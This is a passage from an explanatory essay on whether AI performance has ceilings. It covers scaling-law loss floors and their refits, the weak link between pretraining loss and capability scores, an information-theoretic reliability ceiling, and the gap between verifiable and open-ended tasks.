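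E is a fitted asymptote, like L∞, and estimates of it have also changed. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model estimated E at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from that paper's plots and obtained 1.82. A model with a loss of 2.0 could improve by 0.31 under the first estimate and 0.18 under the second, about 40% less.

They found that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding had biased the published values. Such narrow confidence intervals would have required more than 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it. The best division doesn't depend directly on E, which adds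 the same amount to the loss however the developer divides the compute.

Even a careful fit can leave E uncertain, because curves with different floors can match the same observations. The table compares two made-up loss curves, 1.80 + 1.20 × C^(−0.15) and 1.50 + 1.49 × C^(−0.107), where C is compute relative to the smallest training run.

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.80 | Loss with a floor of 1.50 |
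|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.21 |
| 10 billion | 1.84 | 1.63 |

The curves stay within 0.02 of each other over a thousandfold range of compute. As with the two growth curves for young fish, the difference becomes obvious only far beyond the data.

The estimated floor depends heavily on the chosen formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while a newer one, called Farseer, gave a floor close to zero. The paper suggests that a floor near zero may be more realistic, because a long enough piece of text occurs only once and so has only one continuation. That reasoning does not seem to justify a floor near zero. A passage in a finished dataset has one continuation, but its writer could have continued it differently, and a model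 has to predict text it has not seen.

Leaving out the floor also causes errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six models in the Pythia family, omitting it changed the estimated rate of improvement by a factor of nearly two. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) used a common floor for two types of model but explicitly did not claim that its data had identified the asymptote. It repeated the analysis with floors from 5% to 145% of the fitted value to see whether its conclusions changed.

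A trained model's loss does give a one-sided bound. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the fact that it can't be lower than the true unpredictability of the text, so the lowest loss so far shows how high the floor can be at most. It doesn't show how much lower the floor might be. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte, about 7% below the best loss any model had achieved in the same set-up, 0.638. The researchers tested their results across that range. (These figures use different units and texts from the Chinchilla ones, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

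Loss can also appear to level off and then start falling faster. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken nearly seven years.

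The sudden change may be partly an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of data from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that this explains the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

### Why a floor on prediction error is not a ceiling on tasks

E does not translate into a maximum score, because the loss averages over every token in a text, including many that don't matter for any task. A perfect predictor with a loss of exactly E still couldn't guess the names in a new novel, but that wouldn't stop it from solving equations.

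Models can also improve at tasks while their pretraining loss stays the same, because reinforcement learning comes afterward. Kaplan compared several models on Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
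| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

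Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody can reliably convert a given loss into a list of what a model can and can't do, so even if we knew E exactly, we still wouldn't know the ceiling on most tasks.

### A theoretical limit on reliability

Some limits follow from the task itself. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

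R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. If eight outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the prompt narrows them down to two, 1 bit remains and R* is 2/3.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a message can't add information about anything outside it. If the prompt doesn't indicate which of the two outputs the user wants, a larger model can't determine which one it is either.

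Majumdar divides the missing information into two parts. Some of it, such as a patient's test results, could be added to the prompt. The rest depends on taste or judgment and has no fixed value. Formal proofs and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1. With enough context, the ceiling can also reach 1 for factual questions and medical diagnoses, but not for creative writing.

R* is not a maximum test score. In the example with two remaining outputs, the best possible model would be right 50% of the time, not 67%. If the user would accept either output, the model could be right every time. Majumdar makes a similar point about code, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

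The theorem also assumes that the model's only information is the prompt. Majumdar shows in a second theorem that an agent has a higher ceiling if it gets more information by searching the web or asking the user a question. Reliability here means agreement with a target output, but a model's short story might have little in common with the target and still be better than it.

Accumulating errors could also limit long outputs. If every token has at least a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal error, a model will avoid fatal errors over 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. This assumes that later tokens can't repair the damage, so it applies less well to coding agents, which regularly run their programs and fix mistakes. Majumdar accounts for this with an idealised checker that corrects errors along the way, and argues that such checking works better for code than for poetry.

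The paper doesn't calculate R* for any real task. Its evidence that ceilings differ comes from applying Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index to the best scores on existing benchmarks. When top scores bunched together on mathematics tests, they were nearly perfect, but on most writing tests they bunched well below the maximum. The theory could explain this difference, but so could weak models or inconsistent graders. The theorem follows from its assumptions without this evidence, which doesn't show where the ceiling for writing is.

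### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

They describe this as something agents cannot do yet and plan to repeat the test with better models. They also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their claim is therefore about different rates of progress, and a slower rate doesn't imply a lower ceiling.

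Kapoor and his co-authors call a task verifiable if people can easily check the result, whereas Majumdar calls it verifiable if the prompt determines the answer. The task of proving a famous conjecture may meet both definitions even if mathematicians have failed at it for a century, so a reliability ceiling of 1 doesn't mean that a task is easy.

Training probably explains part of the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests. Scoring a model's choice of research question is much harder. If this difference is the main cause, the gap reflects current training methods, and better ways of judging open-ended work could narrow it.

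### Limits that exist whatever the record shows

AI may still have a limit even if we can't infer one from the best score so far. The average growth of a fish population, for example, levels off even though L_max is a poor guide to the length at which this happens.

We know from how coins work that nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so we don't need record scores to establish that limit. If 20 people each predict 100 flips, the best of them will get about 59 right on average, so the record will probably be above the true ceiling of 50%.

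For most tasks people care about, nobody has an argument that strong. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring AI on unsolved problems. A solution would disprove any claim that the problem was beyond AI. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, since the problem might have no solution, or the right method might not exist yet.
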